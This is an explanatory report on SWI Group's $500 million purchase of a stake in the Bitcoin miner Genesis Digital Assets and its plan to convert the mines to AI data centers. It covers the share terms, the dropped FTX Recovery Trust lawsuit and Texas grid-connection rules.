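# SWI Group's $500 million purchase of Genesis Digital Assets and the conversion of its cryptomining sites to AI data centers

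## What was announced in June 2026

On 15 June 2026 SWI Group, an investment group whose shares trade in Amsterdam, announced that it was paying $500 million for a large shareholding in Genesis Digital Assets (GDA), a privately held company that mines Bitcoin at 15 sites in the United States and Sweden. SWI said it would convert the sites to artificial intelligence (AI) and other high-performance computing. The $500 million covers only the shares, and SWI gave no budget for the conversion in either of the two press releases it issued that day. Rebuilding is the much larger expense. The research group Epoch AI, in *CoreWeave Denton TX*, estimates a capital cost of $9.9 billion for a single former Bitcoin mine in Texas that now runs AI.

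SWI wanted GDA's access to electricity. In its release on the purchase, SWI Group (2026) said GDA had 1.3 gigawatts (GW) of "energized and approved" grid connections, meaning that some can carry power now and others have permission but may still lack equipment. Max-Hervé George, the group's founder and chief executive, said, "Power connectivity is the most valuable commodity in digital infrastructure today." George had an obvious interest in promoting the purchase, but the power shortage is real enough that others had quantified it. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that the analytics firm Gartner predicted about 40% of existing AI data centers would reach the limits of their power supply in 2027.

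### Mines, AI data centers and their customers

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose ledger thousands of computers maintain together, without a bank. New transactions enter the ledger in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner combines its contents with a trial number and runs the result through a hash function, a fixed formula whose output looks random. If the output falls below a threshold, the miner can add the block and collects newly issued bitcoins plus the fees on the block's transactions. Otherwise, the miner tries another number. Nobody knows a shortcut, so miners compete to make the most guesses for the least money. The Bitcoin software resets the threshold about every two weeks to keep blocks arriving roughly ten minutes apart, so adding machines changes how the new coins are divided among miners but not the overall number issued.

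The largest miners own fleets of specialized computers in big warehouses (Fortune, 2025). The chips inside, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), can compute only a single hash formula. A mine also needs cheap electricity, a way to blow the heat out and a modest internet connection. Because it has no customers in the ordinary sense, the operator can switch the machines off for an afternoon when electricity gets expensive and lose only the coins they would have mined.

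An AI data center is also a warehouse of computers, but its chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), general parallel processors that developers use to train AI models and then run them for users. Training a large model may require thousands of GPUs that exchange intermediate results, so the links between machines matter nearly as much as the machines. Customers pay for the computing and expect it to be available when they need it. A company converting a mine therefore removes the computers and most of what connects them. It keeps the land, the electrical equipment that suits the new load and, above all, the right to draw power from the grid.

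Data center developers commonly deal with two kinds of customer, hyperscalers and AI clouds. Hyperscalers are the handful of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run the largest computing clouds. They build their own data centers and also lease them from developers. An AI cloud, or neocloud, is a younger and more specialized company that fills buildings with GPUs and rents out the computing over the network. Bitcoin miners hope to copy CoreWeave, an AI cloud that started out mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In September 2025 Fortune listed OpenAI and Google among its customers. The owner of a converted mine can lease a powered building to a tenant who brings the chips, or buy the chips and run an AI cloud itself, which takes far more capital.

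GDA's 1.3 GW of grid connections is a little more than one large nuclear reactor typically produces, and would cover the average consumption of about a million American homes. The former mine in Denton, Texas, that Epoch AI tracks has 262 megawatts (MW) of IT power, a fifth of GDA's figure, although Epoch counts only the power that reaches the computers while SWI counts grid connections. Stoneweg Europe Stapled Trust's *1Q 2026 business update* (2026) puts Europe's data center capacity at roughly 10,500 MW (the slide lists the unit as megawatt-hours, evidently by mistake). By that estimate, GDA's connections equal about an eighth of the continent's capacity.

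GDA was using only half of this capacity. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics (DCD) reported in *AiOnX secures hyperscale tenant for Irish data center campus outside Dublin* (2026) that the miner was drawing 645 MW, a figure it took from SWI's annual report.

### SWI Group and AiOnX

In March 2025, SWI Group (2025) announced that Icona Capital and Stoneweg would operate as one group under the SWI name. Icona was a London and Luxembourg investment firm that George had established, and Stoneweg was a real estate investor founded in Geneva in 2015. The group's interests included housing, hotels, warehouses, private credit and sports. By June 2026, SWI reported about €10 billion of assets under management and about 280 employees.

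That €10 billion is a poor guide to what SWI can spend because it includes property the group manages for other investors. The balance sheet of the parent company, SWI Capital Holding, is a better guide. It showed total assets of €3.3 billion at the end of 2025 (SWI Capital Holding, 2026). The GDA shares cost about €431 million, equivalent to 13% of those assets.

AiOnX is the group's data center developer, and many headlines named it as GDA's buyer. It got its name in June 2025, when SWI Group (2025) added a fifth site, near Cambridge in England, to four in Ireland, Spain, Denmark and Italy. One of the five was then in development and the other four in what SWI called pre-development. The plan was for 2 GW of capacity at a cost of more than €20 billion. A year later, in the GDA release, SWI described all five as under development. The most detailed account of how far they had got comes from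 Stoneweg Europe Stapled Trust, a Singapore-listed property trust that SWI manages and that has put money into AiOnX. These were its figures in April 2026:

| Site | Power secured (MW) | Target (MW) | AiOnX's share of the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dublin, Ireland | 16 | 179 | 39.8% |
| Madrid, Spain | 200 | 600 | 92% |
| Varde, Denmark | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| Milan, Italy | 150 | 150 | 100% |
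| Cambridge, UK | 530 | 530 | 100% |
| Total | 1,696 | 2,259 | |

None of this computing capacity was available to use yet. The trust called the projects "early-stage" and promoted the fact that its first investment in AiOnX had gained 41% in value before AiOnX had completed a data center. The first 16 MW, in Dublin, was due to open in late 2026. SWI called AiOnX "wholly owned", which is imprecise because the trust had bought about 7% of it in June 2025.

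AiOnX was a developer with big plans and a good deal of secured power, but it had no data centers open. TechRadar's description of it in *Cracks in the crypto world* as a "top data center provider" was therefore a poor fit.

Simon Garing, who runs the trust's management company, told analysts that a major US hyperscaler had leased all 179 MW planned in Dublin. Neither SWI nor the trust named the company, but DCD, citing the Irish newspaper Business Post and environmental filings, reported that it was Amazon. Documents that DCD saw indicated a 20-year lease on the first building, with two options to extend by five years each. A hyperscaler would examine a developer closely before signing for that long, so the lease gives some credibility to SWI's promise to build to the same standard in Texas. But it covers 8% of AiOnX's planned capacity, and the part of the leased capacity near completion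 is tiny compared with what SWI acquired an interest in through GDA.

SWI's claim that the combined group has 3.6 GW of "AI-ready" capacity, which it said was among the largest held by any single firm, also calls for caution. The total combines 2.3 GW from AiOnX with 1.3 GW from GDA. On the day of the announcement, AiOnX's capacity consisted of unfinished projects in Europe, and GDA's consisted of grid connections for Bitcoin mining in the United States and Sweden.

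### Genesis Digital Assets

GDA is named after the genesis block, the first block in a cryptocurrency's ledger, and is unrelated to the crypto lender Genesis. The business dates back to 2013, according to Fortune's short profile *Genesis Digital Assets*. It took its present form in April 2021, when Genesis Mining, an older crypto mining company, launched it as a partnership of five founders (Genesis Mining, 2021). Marco Streng and Marco Krohn came from Genesis Mining. Abdumalik Mirakhmedov, Andrey Kim and Rashit Makhat were mining executives whom Streng had met while looking for a partner to help grow the business. That September, GDA raised $431 million in a round led by Paradigm, a crypto investment firm.

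CoinDesk reported in *Bitcoin Miner GDA Expands West Texas Facilities With 50 MW Deployment* (2025) that, in February 2025, GDA had 20 data centers on several continents and 600 MW of power, and was adding 50 MW at Pyote and Vernon in West Texas. By the time of the SWI deal, GDA was down to 15 sites, in Texas, North Carolina, South Carolina and Sweden. SWI mentioned in *SWI becomes an NVIDIA Cloud Partner (NCP)* that it has since renamed the company SWI Digital.

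The Vernon mine, which GDA calls Rowdy, is on the grounds of the retired Oklaunion Power Station, according to *SWI Digital*, an entry in the trade directory Baxtel. DCD reported that GDA had opened three mines in South Carolina totaling 33 MW: an 18 MW facility in a former textile warehouse near Anderson, and two between Union and Lockhart that total 15 MW.

Most of GDA's power capacity is in Texas. According to DCD's summary of its annual report, SWI identified three Texas sites that it called "hyperscaler-grade", with a combined 900 MW, and said it could bring them to market within two years. The other twelve sites have about 400 MW in total, an average of 33 MW each. The plan to turn GDA into an AI company therefore depends mostly on the three Texas sites. SWI named no tenant for any GDA site in June.

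### From press release to headline

SWI Group had already announced the spending in February. In *Euronext Amsterdam listed SWI Stoneweg Icona Group expands digital footprint* (2026), published on 24 February, it announced a binding agreement to spend $330 million on interests in an American company, on top of a $170 million purchase to which it had committed on 1 February, for a total of $500 million. SWI gave the same figures for its eventual stake as it would in June, but it did not name the company or mention Bitcoin, referring instead to "digital infrastructure and technology-enabled businesses".

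On 11 May, in a story mainly about the Irish lease, DCD reported, citing SWI's annual report, that the unidentified company was a Bitcoin miner and that SWI was buying a majority of it. SWI declined to comment. DCD later described this story as a report of talks, which understates how far the deal had progressed, since SWI had told the market about binding agreements nearly three months earlier.

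SWI then issued two releases on 15 June. In one, it named GDA and gave the price of $500 million. In the other, SWI Group (2026) announced a further binding agreement to buy enough shares to reach a majority, but gave no price. The press largely treated the two as a single purchase. The same day, DCD reported in *AiOnX completes $500m Genesis Digital Assets deal* (2026) that AiOnX had acquired a majority stake for $500 million and that SWI now held 77% of the miner. IPE Real Assets, a property investment magazine, named SWI as the buyer and gave the stake as 38.3%. Both percentages come from SWI's release, where they measure different things.

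TechRadar's article followed on 23 June and drew on DCD's reporting. In the text, the writer, Rahim Amir, correctly gave the value of the transaction as $500 million. But the headline said AiOnX was "spending $500 million to turn former cryptomining sites into AI cloud facilities", which mistakes the price of the shares for the cost of the building work. "Former" was also premature, because SWI referred to GDA's "current digital asset mining operations".

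SWI described its AI plans differently in its two releases. In the one that gave the price, it mentioned only AI and high-performance computing workloads, which could mean either leasing out data centers or running a cloud service. In the other, it promised "vertically integrated cloud and AI computing capacity" and pointed to Polarise, a German AI cloud company in which it had agreed to buy a majority stake. DCD reported this as a plan to sell "neocloud services to the hyperscalers", but SWI had not said who would buy the computing. In August, SWI Group listed enterprises, research institutions and AI developers as the customers for its planned cloud.

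## What the $500 million bought

The $500 million bought a minority stake in GDA. SWI Group said it would hold about 38.3% of the total shareholding and about 77.2% "by value" of the $1.124 billion liquidation preference, which is the money GDA's preferred shareholders are entitled to receive first if the company is sold. Press reports of a 77% majority stake were wrong because that figure is SWI's share of the preference, not of the company.

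### Preferred and ordinary shares

If a company has only ordinary shares, someone who owns a tenth of them gets a tenth of whatever is left after the company has paid its debts. Investors who buy into a young company at a high valuation often want more protection, so they ask for preferred shares. These carry a liquidation preference, a fixed sum that the holder receives before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company is sold or wound up. The sum is usually what the original investor paid. The preference stays with the share, so a later buyer is entitled to the full sum even if they paid much less for the share.

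Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders own 50 ordinary shares, and investors own 50 preferred shares, which let them claim $10 per share, or $500 in all, before the founders receive anything. An investor with 40 of the preferred shares owns 40% of the company but can claim 80% of that $500. Similarly, SWI owns 38.3% of GDA's shares and can claim 77.2% of the money that goes to preferred holders first.

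If SWI bought only preferred shares and each carried the same preference, about half of all GDA shares would be preferred. But the preferences probably differed. GDA had several classes of preferred stock, according to International Business Times' *A former bitcoin mining company bought after FTX's collapse* (2026), a flattering profile of George by an outside contributor. Investors who buy at different valuations usually get different preferences per share.

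SWI paid about 58 cents on the dollar for its share of the preference, which is about $868 million (77.2% of $1.124 billion). Unlike a debt, the preference doesn't have to be paid by any particular date, and SWI's share is worth the full amount only if GDA is worth enough to cover it.

### What SWI would receive from a sale

SWI did not publish the terms of the shares when it announced the purchase, so the payouts in the table below are based on assumptions. The table assumes that SWI's 38.3% consists entirely of preferred shares and that the sale price is net of GDA's debts and the costs of the sale. It also assumes that a preferred holder can either take the preference or convert each share into one ordinary share. The middle columns show three possible rankings among the preferred holders. The last column shows what SWI would receive for its 38.3% if no GDA share carried a preference.

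| Sale price of GDA | SWI ranks equally with other preferred holders | SWI ranks ahead of them | SWI ranks behind them | 38.3% with no preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 billion | $386 million | $500 million | $244 million | $192 million |
| $1.1 billion | $849 million | $868 million | $844 million | $421 million |
| $3 billion | $1,149 million | $1,149 million | $1,149 million | $1,149 million |

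A $500 million sale would cover less than half of the $1.124 billion preference, so ordinary shareholders would get nothing. If all preferred shares ranked equally, SWI would receive 77.2% of the money, or $386 million, and lose $114 million on its purchase. Ranking matters most when the sale price is this low. If the other preferred holders ranked first, they would take $256 million and leave SWI with $244 million.

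A sale at $1.1 billion would almost cover the preference, so SWI would collect nearly all of its $868 million regardless of how its shares ranked. In a $3 billion sale, SWI would receive more by giving up the preference and converting its shares, because its 38.3% would be worth $1.149 billion.

With equal ranking, SWI would get its $500 million back if GDA sold for about $648 million. Without the preference, the price would have to be about $1.3 billion. The preference therefore gives SWI considerable protection if the AI plan fails. It also means that SWI would receive $868 million at any price between about $1.12 billion and $2.27 billion. Ordinary shareholders would gain from every extra dollar in that range, so they would have good reason to hold out for a higher offer.

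Holders of "participating" preferred shares take their preference first and then also share in what is left. If GDA's shares worked this way, SWI would collect about $1.59 billion from a $3 billion sale, compared with $2.32 billion for a true 77.2% stake. The press's 77.2% figure is therefore roughly right for SWI's share of the proceeds if GDA sells at a low price, but far too high if GDA becomes valuable.

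The protection could also shrink as GDA converts its sites. Lenders are repaid before any shareholder, so if GDA borrows for the work, the new debt will rank ahead of SWI's $868 million.

### Alameda's investment

Most of GDA's preferred shares probably date from the crypto boom of 2021 and early 2022. Paradigm led one funding round in that period, but Alameda Research, the personal hedge fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, spent far more on GDA shares. Bankman-Fried also co-founded the crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, and he is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud and conspiracy.

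Alameda spent about $1.15 billion on GDA shares between August 2021 and April 2022. Most public information about the purchases comes from the FTX Recovery Trust, which collects money for FTX's creditors and later sued to get the $1.15 billion back. Bloomberg Government's *FTX Trust Sues Crypto Miner Genesis Digital Over $1.15 Billion* (2025) summarizes the trust's complaint, which describes GDA as a miner based in Kazakhstan that got cheap energy through connections to the country's former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev. After China cracked down on mining in 2021, many miners moved to Kazakhstan and strained its grid. Kazakhstan introduced a tax on crypto miners and rationed energy. The trust said this led GDA to look for money to move to the United States and expand there. If so, Alameda may have helped pay for some of the American sites that SWI wanted five years later.

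But much of the money never reached the company. Alameda bought shares directly from two of GDA's founders. Rashit Makhat received $470 million and Marco Krohn $80.9 million in February 2022, according to cryptonews' *FTX Trust Sues Genesis Digital for $1.15B Clawback Over Alleged Fraudulent Transfers* (2025). The total, $550.9 million, is 48% of what Alameda spent, slightly less than the "over half" reported in Blockworks' *FTX Trust sues Genesis Digital over $1.15B transfers*. The remaining amount, about $599 million, presumably went to GDA itself.

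GDA's valuation rose from $3.25 billion in July 2021 to between $8.3 billion and $12.2 billion that November. One of its board members called the increase "insane and off-market", according to the trust. Bankman-Fried's last deal valued GDA at roughly $5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that International Business Times cited. SWI's purchase in June 2026 valued the company at about $1.3 billion, if every share was worth the same.

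### The lawsuit and its dismissal

The trust sued GDA, its affiliates, Makhat and Krohn in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware on 22 September 2025. It wanted the whole $1.15 billion back and said most of the money had come from FTX customers' deposits.

The trust relied on fraudulent transfer law, which lets the representatives of a bankrupt business recover money that it paid out improperly before it failed. Blockworks reported that the trust alleged both actual and constructive fraud, under federal bankruptcy law and a Delaware statute. Actual fraud requires intent to cheat creditors, but the trust could prove constructive fraud without it, by showing that the payer was insolvent at the time and got much less than its money's worth. The valuations were therefore central to the case, because an insolvent fund that paid a fair price for GDA shares would have swapped one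 asset for another and left its creditors no worse off.

Bloomberg Government reported that the trust said the FTX business was already insolvent when Alameda bought the shares at "outrageously inflated prices". The trust also alleged that Bankman-Fried had ignored warnings, including the energy crisis in Kazakhstan, unaudited accounts, a lack of interest from other large investors, and reports linking GDA to money laundering and tax evasion. These were allegations by a plaintiff trying to recover as much as possible, and the claim about other investors is hard to reconcile with the $431 million that GDA raised in September 2021.

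GDA asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026. One of its arguments, reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026), was that it should not have to defend itself in an American bankruptcy court because it had its headquarters in Dubai and no offices in the United States. That argument is in tension with SWI's description of GDA as a platform with operations "primarily in the USA", though owning mines in a country does not automatically expose a foreign company to every lawsuit there, especially one about the sale of its shares.

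On 15 June 2026, the trust dropped all its claims "with prejudice", so it cannot bring them again. SWI announced its purchase the same day. The case ended without a judgment on whether Alameda had overpaid.

The dismissal made SWI's shares more valuable. If the trust had won damages from GDA, it would have become a creditor and collected before any shareholder. If it had won only the $599 million that presumably reached the company, a $1.1 billion sale would have left $501 million for shareholders, and SWI's payout would have fallen from $849 million to about $387 million. A judgment for the full $1.15 billion against GDA would have left SWI with nothing from that sale. SWI agreed to the purchase in February, while the suit was pending, and this risk probably explains part of the discount on the preference.

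### Whether the trust sold the shares

SWI did not name a seller in either of its June releases. The FTX Recovery Trust is the most likely seller, since it collects the assets of the failed FTX business and Alameda had been a large shareholder in GDA. This is an inference from dates and amounts, and the dates are the better evidence. SWI paid the $500 million on Friday, 12 June, according to International Business Times, and the trust filed its dismissal on the next working day.

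The form of the dismissal also suggests a settlement. A plaintiff who voluntarily drops a federal case can normally bring it again, but the trust gave up that right. Plaintiffs usually want something in return for that, and cash for the shares would be a natural choice. International Business Times described George as having taken control "after resolving FTX-related litigation", which implies that SWI helped end the suit. The trust's lawyers did not respond when Bloomberg Law asked why they had dropped it.

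The $1.124 billion liquidation preference is the combined claim of all GDA's preferred holders, who probably included investors from the Paradigm round. It is therefore not comparable with Alameda's own spending of $1.15 billion, though the two figures are close. If the founders sold Alameda ordinary shares, only the other $599 million of its purchases would have come with a preference. SWI bought $868 million of preference, so in that case at least one other holder must also have sold to SWI.

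SWI's February announcements are consistent with a second seller, because they split its commitment into $330 million and $170 million. At 58 cents on the dollar, $599 million of preference would have cost about $345 million, which is close to the larger part, though that may well be a coincidence.

Most likely, the trust sold its shares to SWI and dropped the suit as part of the same deal, perhaps while other investors sold as well. If the trust received the entire $500 million, it recovered about 43% of what Alameda had spent. It is less likely that GDA settled with the trust separately, or that the trust gave up because it came to doubt it could win in an American court, since either happening on the day SWI announced the purchase would be a remarkable coincidence.

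### From 38.3% to over 70%

A holder of 38.3% can usually be outvoted, and GDA's shareholders had trouble agreeing. International Business Times reported that, according to some of them, the lawsuit and the split of ownership among several classes of preferred stock had together held up every strategic decision. GDA needs to be able to make such decisions if it is to replace a working Bitcoin business with AI data centers. The second agreement that SWI Group announced on 15 June would give it a majority. SWI warned that the release might contain inside information, the European Union's legal term for unpublished facts that could move a share price, but did not disclose the price or the number of shares.

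On 13 August SWI Group said it had secured a controlling stake of over 70% "through acquisitions and restructuring", with Morgan Stanley as its financial adviser. It again gave no price. A restructuring can raise a shareholder's percentage without a purchase. For example, GDA could have exchanged preferred shares for a larger number of ordinary ones, or canceled other shareholders' shares. SWI may also have given up some of its preference in return for a larger share of the company, in which case the payouts in the table no longer apply.

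The stake had grown by at least 31.7 percentage points since June. At the average price of the first purchase, that many shares would have cost about $414 million, bringing the total to about $914 million. The actual total could be much lower or higher. The shares SWI did not own in June made up 61.7% of the company but carried only $256 million of preference, so most of them should have been worth less than the ones it had bought. But the lawsuit was over and the remaining owners knew SWI wanted control, so they were in a good position to ask for more.

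SWI described the stake more precisely in its report for the first half of 2026, which the French financial news site ABC Bourse summarized in *SWI affiche 631,6 millions d’euros de bénéfice net au premier semestre 2026* (2026). SWI said that after the half-year ended on 30 June, it raised its holding to about 70% of the voting rights and took control. SWI can now direct GDA's strategy, but it may not be entitled to 70% of the company's value, because voting rights can differ from a shareholder's portion of the proceeds from a sale, particularly in a company with several classes of shares.

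### The price per megawatt

Data center investors often compare deals by price per megawatt of power. SWI bought 38.3% of GDA's shares, which corresponds to about 498 of the company's 1,300 MW, at a price of $1.0 million per MW. Dividing the $500 million by all 1,300 MW gives $0.38 million per MW, which understates the price by a factor of 2.6 because SWI did not buy the whole company.

The corrected figure is an upper estimate of GDA's implied value because it treats SWI's shares as ordinary shares, although part of the $500 million paid for their preference. If GDA was worth no more than the $1.124 billion that preferred holders could claim first, SWI bought 77.2% of its value, again assuming the preferred shares rank equally. That would make the whole company worth $648 million, or $0.50 million per MW. The June price therefore implied a value between $0.5 million and $1.0 million per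 MW. Including GDA's debts, which a buyer of the whole company would also take on, would raise both figures.

The number of megawatts is also uncertain. SWI has since lowered its figure for GDA's grid connections from 1.3 GW to about 1.2 GW, which raises the upper estimate to $1.09 million per MW. Counting only the 645 MW that the mines were drawing raises it to about $2.0 million per MW.

SWI appears to have valued its GDA stake well above the purchase price. ABC Bourse reported that SWI made a net profit of €631.6 million in the first half of 2026, mainly because of the value it recorded for the stake. SWI had paid about €431 million, so if the whole profit came from GDA, it was valuing the stake at roughly €1.06 billion ($1.23 billion) less than three weeks after the purchase. Deloitte reviewed the accounts, a lighter check than a full audit.

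That is more than the $868 million SWI could claim as a preference, so the valuation must assume that GDA is worth much more than all its preferences combined. The valuation implies that the company is worth $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion, or $1.6 million to $2.5 million per MW, depending on whether the shares are participating. The end of the lawsuit justifies some of the increase. But the profit was an accounting gain that brought in no cash, and whether it lasts depends largely on what GDA's grid connections are worth to companies that run AI.

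## Checking the power and the land

A company that wants to build an AI data center in Texas can buy land within months but may wait years for electricity. It has to ask the local utility for a connection. The utility and the grid operator then study whether the existing lines and power plants can handle the extra load. If they can, the company signs an agreement and puts up money, and the utility builds any missing lines and substations before turning on the power. At a working Bitcoin mine, these steps are already complete.

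### The case for buying a mine

Texas has a long queue for new grid connections. In June 2026, large customers were requesting 438 GW from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state. Almost 90% of that was for data centers, according to Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026). By late July the total was 474 GW, according to a presentation by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2026). The grid's peak demand in the very hot summer of 2023 was about 85 GW.

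Much of the queue will never be built. Some requests are speculative, and some developers ask for power in several places while intending to build in only one. But serious projects have to wait while ERCOT works out which requests are real.

Equipment causes further delays. In 2025, buyers commonly waited two years or more for a large power transformer, which lowers the voltage of electricity from the transmission lines. High-voltage switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate faults, often took more than a year. A large mine usually has both already. GDA's biggest known mine, at Pyote in West Texas, has a substation that can carry 400 MW, according to Data Center Map's *AiOnX Pyote*. That is about twice what the mine was due to use after its 2025 expansion.

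In September 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that Bitcoin miners had 6.3 GW at large operating sites and another 2.5 GW under construction, and called them the "fastest way to obtain electricity with the lowest execution risk". CARNM, a New Mexico association of commercial realtors, republished an article with these figures. Morgan Stanley later gained an interest in the matter when it advised SWI on the GDA acquisition, but the long queue for grid connections supports its argument.

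The argument applies only to power that a mine can already draw, because extra power can take as long to get at a mine as anywhere else. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* (2026) describes a former mine in Afton, Texas, that now runs AI. Its owner has another 2.7 GW under study there, and Epoch does not expect that power before 2029.

### What a buyer should ask for

Seyfarth Shaw told clients that the winning projects in Texas are the ones with the most credible and financeable path to power, which may not have the best land. A buyer can test most of a seller's claims with documents:

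| Check | Document that proves it | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energized capacity | Utility's confirmation and a year of meter readings | The buyer pays for 300 MW, but only 100 MW can flow until the utility builds a substation |
| Firm supply | Connection agreement and power contract | The supplier can cut off the site on hot afternoons |
| Rights that survive a sale or change of use | The relevant contract clauses and permits, with written consents | The supplier ends the contract or raises the price |
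| Size of each site | Utility study of the maximum load at that location | The advertised total consists of sites too small for the customer |
| Fiber | Route maps and signed offers for two separate routes | One cut cable takes the site offline |
| Land and water | Deed or long lease, survey, and water supply agreement | The landlord refuses consent, or the cooling equipment does not fit |
| Noise and local consent | Zoning confirmation, permits and a sound survey | Neighbors sue, or local officials block construction |

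For the first check, SWI did not publish how much of GDA's power was energized and how much was only approved. Its release gave a combined figure of 1.3 GW for "energized and approved" connections. At the end of the release, SWI described GDA as having "over 1.3 GW of energized land", which implies that all of it was live. GDA was drawing 645 MW, so its energized capacity was probably between that figure and 1.3 GW. Much of the other 655 MW was probably only approved, because a miner might leave some live capacity idle when Bitcoin prices are low, but leaving half of it idle would be expensive.

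### Firm and interruptible power

Energized capacity can be interruptible. A utility must provide a firm supply at all times except in a grid emergency. A customer with an interruptible supply agrees to cut its use on request, in return for a payment or a lower price. CoinDesk reported in 2025 that GDA would be paid for switching off its West Texas machines when grid demand peaked. If that arrangement is voluntary, the supply may still be firm.

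Mines tolerate interruptions because each guess at a block is independent of the last. A mine that shuts down for four hours on 50 days of the year loses 200 hours, or 2.3% of its mining time. Those are often the hours when electricity is most expensive, so the mine may even make more money than if it had kept running.

An AI customer might have a contract promising 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Two hundred hours of shutdowns would be more than 200 times that limit. A company serving a chatbot would lose its users during each shutdown. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work in step, so a power cut stops them all and destroys the work done since the last saved copy. Leaving GPUs idle also costs much more than leaving mining machines idle. But some AI work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, can wait, and backup power can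 keep a site running during an interruption.

Running without interruption also makes electricity more expensive. Texas has long charged large customers for transmission according to their use during four summer peaks, so a mine can avoid most of the charge by switching off at those times. A data center that runs constantly can't do this, so a mine's low electricity costs may not carry over to AI.

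### Contracts, land and location

SWI bought shares in GDA, so GDA's companies remain parties to their power contracts and leases, which don't have to be transferred one by one. But contracts often let the other party withdraw or renegotiate when control of a company changes, and control of GDA changed in the summer of 2026. A power supplier that agreed to serve a mine it could switch off may also want different terms for a data center that it can't switch off.

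GDA does not control every site where it mines. In an announcement published by the Odessa American, GDA said a hosting arrangement with Lonestar Dream gave it access to about 36 MW at the Tarbush data center in Pecos, Texas. The host in such an arrangement usually keeps the land and the grid connection. If that is the case here, GDA would need Lonestar Dream's agreement to convert the site, and SWI should not count the 36 MW as its own.

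The ownership of the Pyote site is also unclear. *Data Centers in Texas*, the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' register of projects that qualify for a tax exemption, also lists Lonestar Dream as the owner of a data center called Pyote. The exemption ended in February 2026, and the entry may refer to a different facility in the area or to an earlier arrangement. A deed would show who owns the site.

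Whether a site's operator owns the land can matter to a tenant. The Bitcoin miner Riot Platforms bought the land under its mine in Rockdale, Texas, and then leased part of the site's capacity to the chip company AMD, according to Foley, the law firm that advised Riot.

Pyote is about 380 miles from Dallas, but a signal needs only about 6 milliseconds to make the round trip through fiber, and distance from users hardly matters for training. However, mines need only modest internet connections, so a converted site may need new cables, preferably along two separate routes.

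Other companies' choices suggest that these locations are acceptable. The state register lists Amazon as the occupant of the miner Cipher's Black Pearl site, 12 miles from Pyote. It also lists the AI cloud company Nscale at the Cedarvale site, 13 miles away. GDA's Rowdy mine near Vernon is about 2.5 miles from a planned Google data center, according to Baxtel. These neighbors may bring in fiber and skilled workers, but they will also compete with GDA for power and labor.

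Water and local consent are harder to judge from a distance. The Bureau of Economic Geology at the University of Texas lists water, land use, transmission and workforce among the constraints on data centers in the state. Replacing a mine's fans with AI cooling equipment can change its noise and water use, so neighbors who accepted the mine may object to the data center.

### How Texas treats a mine that changes use

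In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in response to the rush of large electricity customers. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 20 June, according to a summary by the law firm Bracewell (2025). The law requires the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, to set standards for new or expanded connections at sites that need more than 75 MW, as Foley's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains.

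That wording favors a mine that changes its computers but not its power use. If Pyote replaced 195 MW of mining machines with 195 MW of AI equipment, its connection would be neither new nor expanded, so on a plain reading the standards would not apply. They would apply if the site grew to 370 MW. Rowdy was due to reach 70 MW in 2025, just below the threshold, so almost any substantial expansion would bring it under the standards.

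Customers covered by the standards must help pay for their connections, according to Weil's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Colocation Rules for Data Centers*. On 12 March 2026, the regulator voted to publish its draft rule, which would add "substantial financial obligations and disclosure requirements" (Boldt, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, 2026). Mondaq's *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas* lists study fees and proof that the customer controls the site among the planned requirements. These rules are meant to keep other electricity customers from paying for lines to data centers that never open.

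The law also requires large customers that connect after 31 December 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off in an emergency. An older mine may avoid this requirement as long as it keeps its existing connection, which is another advantage of energized capacity.

In June 2026, the regulator approved a new process for studying connection requests in groups, starting with Batch Zero. *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described the proposal as a way to streamline approvals. By 28 July, about 205 GW of requests were preliminarily eligible for Batch Zero, according to Seyfarth Shaw. That is less than half of the queue but more than twice the grid's 2023 peak demand.

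Governor Abbott then ordered an audit of every data center request to connect to the Texas grid, as Patel reported on 4 August in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Projects that did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid. Later that month, officials discussed the effects of pausing new data center connections, and ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that some companies, including the Bitcoin miner MARA, quickly accepted the governor's standards.

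The pause made power already flowing more valuable, because competitors could not easily get more of it. It also made approved but unbuilt capacity riskier, because if ERCOT treats GDA's unbuilt connections as requests still in the queue, SWI may have to disclose more and wait longer before it can use them. The missing breakdown of energized and approved power therefore matters more than when SWI announced the purchase.

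### Where the 1.3 GW is

SWI did not publish a list of the 15 sites with their capacities. Public records give capacities for eight, including Pyote, Rowdy and the three in South Carolina. *Genesis Digital Assets commences work on new 40MW mining data center* (Dunn, 2022) gives the capacity for Carterville in West Texas, and *GDA Expands its Bitcoin Mining Capacity in Nordics with New Facility* (Genesis Digital Assets, 2023) gives it for Porjus in Sweden.

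| Site | Location | Reported capacity (MW) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyote | Ward County, Texas | 195 | CoinDesk |
| Rowdy | Near Vernon, Texas | 70 | CoinDesk |
| Carterville | Glasscock County, Texas | 40 | Dunn |
| Tarbush (hosted) | Pecos, Texas | 36 | Odessa American |
| Anderson | South Carolina | 18 | DCD |
| Union and Lockhart (two sites) | South Carolina | 15 | DCD |
| Porjus | Sweden | 8 | Genesis Digital Assets |
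| Total | | 382 | |

The 382 MW total is 29% of the 1.3 GW and 59% of the power GDA was drawing. Some of these figures are several years old, and the mines may have grown since.

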